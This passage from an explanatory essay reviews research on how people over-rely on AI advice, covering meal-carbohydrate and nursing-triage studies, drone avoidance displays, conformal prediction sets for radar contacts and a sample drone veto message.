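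The book reviews were an exception, where people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot those mistakes. The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases but didn't make them more accurate overall; doubting an answer is little help to someone who can't work out a better one.

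### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. To make people think harder, they required participants to either give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or click a button to see it.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

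| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Obstacle before explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, and did not reduce their overall score. Even so, on the meals the AI got wrong, they did much worse than people who had no AI. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly in their effects. This is encouraging for urgent decisions, since clicking a button takes much less than 30 seconds, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

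People who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it again, tended to do worse when it was wrong. So an organisation that asks operators which display they prefer may end up with one that makes the machine's mistakes harder to notice. But it can't ignore their preferences, because operators may switch off systems they dislike, as F-16 pilots did with warning systems that annoyed them. When the AI was wrong, the obstacles significantly increased the share of fully correct answers, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, only among people who enjoy mental effort.

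### The red bar on the nurses' screens

Engineers at Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient. They reviewed some cases without help, while for others the AI showed the probability that the patient would need emergency care, added notes to the relevant data, or did both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases with and without AI. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger fall means participants worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

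The notes did little to prevent this, even when they didn't support the AI's prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which outweighed everything else on the screen. The participants seem to have read the same data differently after seeing the bar, and the engineers don't think they had stopped trying.

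These figures compare the best and worst predictions, so they don't show whether the AI would do more harm than good overall. If every prediction matched one of these extremes, the AI would improve average performance as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. But that average could hide avoidable deaths, because the AI got some cases wrong that nurses working alone found easy.

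The engineers' first rule for designers is that a machine should show people how its model of the world differs from reality, even when it hasn't detected the difference. It can't report such an error directly, but its display can show details of the information it is using, such as the date of its map or the time of a transponder's last reply, and a person may notice that the information is out of date.

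### Forbidden headings or a safe route?

A pilot can tell that a limit is close from the chevrons in the F-16 or the weakening response of a gradual safety filter. Other displays show where the limit lies or how to stay inside it. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026), nine professional drone pilots watched videos of two displays meant to keep a drone away from other aircraft. One marked the headings to avoid with yellow bands around a compass. The other drew a safe route and showed how close the two aircraft would come. Eight pilots preferred the route display, and the ninth had no preference.

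The bands changed often and showed only which headings to avoid at that moment, not how to resolve the conflict. In the videos, a simulated pilot turned to the nearest permitted heading, turned back towards the destination as the band receded, and then had to turn away again. In one encounter the drone ended up flying alongside the other aircraft without ever getting past it, even though the simulated pilot had followed the guidance throughout.

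This is modest evidence for the route display. The pilots only watched videos, and both encounters suited that display. Its software also came from NLR, where two of the researchers work. The pilots correctly picked the diagram that matched what they had just seen about as often with the bands (78%) as with the route (81%).

The route is also closer to a command, the kind of display that did the most harm in the icing study when it was wrong. It depends on the other aircraft keeping to its declared route. Drawing the route on top of the bands, as one pilot's comment suggested, would be a good compromise because the pilot could see both the recommended path and the headings it was meant to avoid.

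### Lists with a guarantee

When the evidence supports more than one answer, a display can list all the plausible ones. A prediction set is such a list, with a guarantee of how often it will contain the correct answer. The usual method for making one, conformal prediction, works with any system that scores the possible answers.

Suppose a system scores each radar contact on four possible identities, and its engineers want lists of identities that include the true one at least 90% of the time.

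1. They take 99 past contacts that the system didn't see in training and whose true identities they know.
2. For each contact, they note the score that the system gave to the true identity.
3. They rank these 99 scores from highest to lowest and find the 90th, which in this example is 0.15.
4. For every new contact, the display lists each identity that scores at least 0.15.

If a new contact scores 0.55 as a missile, 0.30 as a fighter, 0.10 as an airliner and 0.05 as a drone, the display shows "missile or fighter".

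If the new contact is like a random draw from the same mix as the other 99, the score of its true identity is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. A score in the top 90 places is at least as high as the cut-off, so the list includes the true identity at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the scores aren't calibrated, and poor scores mostly make the lists longer.

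The guarantee holds on average across all contacts, but not necessarily for each type. If 5% of contacts are airliners, the lists could leave out the true identity of every airliner and still meet the 90% target. Engineers can set a separate cut-off for each type, but they need enough past examples of each. The guarantee also fails if the mix of contacts changes, as it may when a war starts or an enemy adopts new tactics.

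In 2003, a display reading "missile or friendly aircraft" might have given the Patriot crew a reason to wait for more evidence before firing on the Tornado. That would have required calibration data with enough descending friendly aircraft, and the crew would still have had little time to decide.

### A sample veto message

A veto message could state the limit, the margin, the time left, the reason, the assumptions and whether they still hold, and the cost of overriding. The message below is an invented illustration. The gatekeeper has objected to the route of a surveillance drone that is following a vehicle, and the drone's commander sees this:

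| **HELICOPTER AHEAD. TURN RIGHT WITHIN 20 SECONDS.** | |
|---|---|
| Limit | Stay 1,000 m from other aircraft |
| Margin | This route passes 300 m from it, 700 m too close |
| Reason | Crossing from the right at the same height |
| Assumptions | Position is current: **NO, 15 seconds old**. Course is steady: **UNKNOWN** |
| If you override | Possible collision with a crewed aircraft |
| If you turn | Vehicle out of view for about 2 minutes |

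The line on assumptions addresses the problem at Mount Salak, where the captain blamed a correct warning on a database error. If the display had shown when someone last checked the map, he could have relied on more than a guess. The last two lines describe the stakes, including the downside of obeying, which the Philadelphia hospitals discovered only when patients' treatment was delayed.

The message gives no overall confidence figure. A well-calibrated one would be worth adding, but it could stay high after its data went out of date, whereas the commander can interpret a plain fact like "15 seconds old".

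Commanders might still misread a failed assumption as permission to override. At 60 metres per second, the helicopter would have flown 900 metres since its last reported position. If it has turned, it could be well clear of the drone, or much closer than the message suggests. A commander who wants to keep the vehicle in view may consider only the possibility that the helicopter is clear. "May be closer than shown" would be a safer wording. Researchers could test this wording with a mix of correct and incorrect vetoes.

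### Can anyone read it in three seconds?

The message has nearly 70 words. A typical adult reads about four words a second, so reading it all would take about 17 seconds and leave three to turn. Sadler and colleagues also note that giving reasons can do harm in an emergency if reading them delays the decision.

The first line takes less than two seconds to read and is enough for someone willing to obey. But it is a command, and a person with three seconds to act has no time to check whether it is wrong. It is better to settle such urgent decisions in advance, through a standing order to obey or through automation.

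Drone crews often have more time to respond. Stroeve and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which remote pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to this kind of guidance, including time to coordinate with air traffic control. In their own videos, the route display gave its first advice more than two and a half minutes before the aircraft would have collided. Early advice gives crews time to read the reasons, but it also leads to more needless vetoes.

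The operator and the commander also need different parts of the message. The operator can act on the first line and turn the drone, while the commander reads the rest and decides whether to resume the original route. This works if the drone has somewhere safe to wait. An air defence crew facing a ballistic missile can't postpone the decision in the same way.

Some of the information should appear before any veto. The display could show that the helicopter's position is out of date as soon as the reports stop arriving, while the commander still has time to ask about it. A similar notice about their IFF could have helped the sailors on the Gettysburg.
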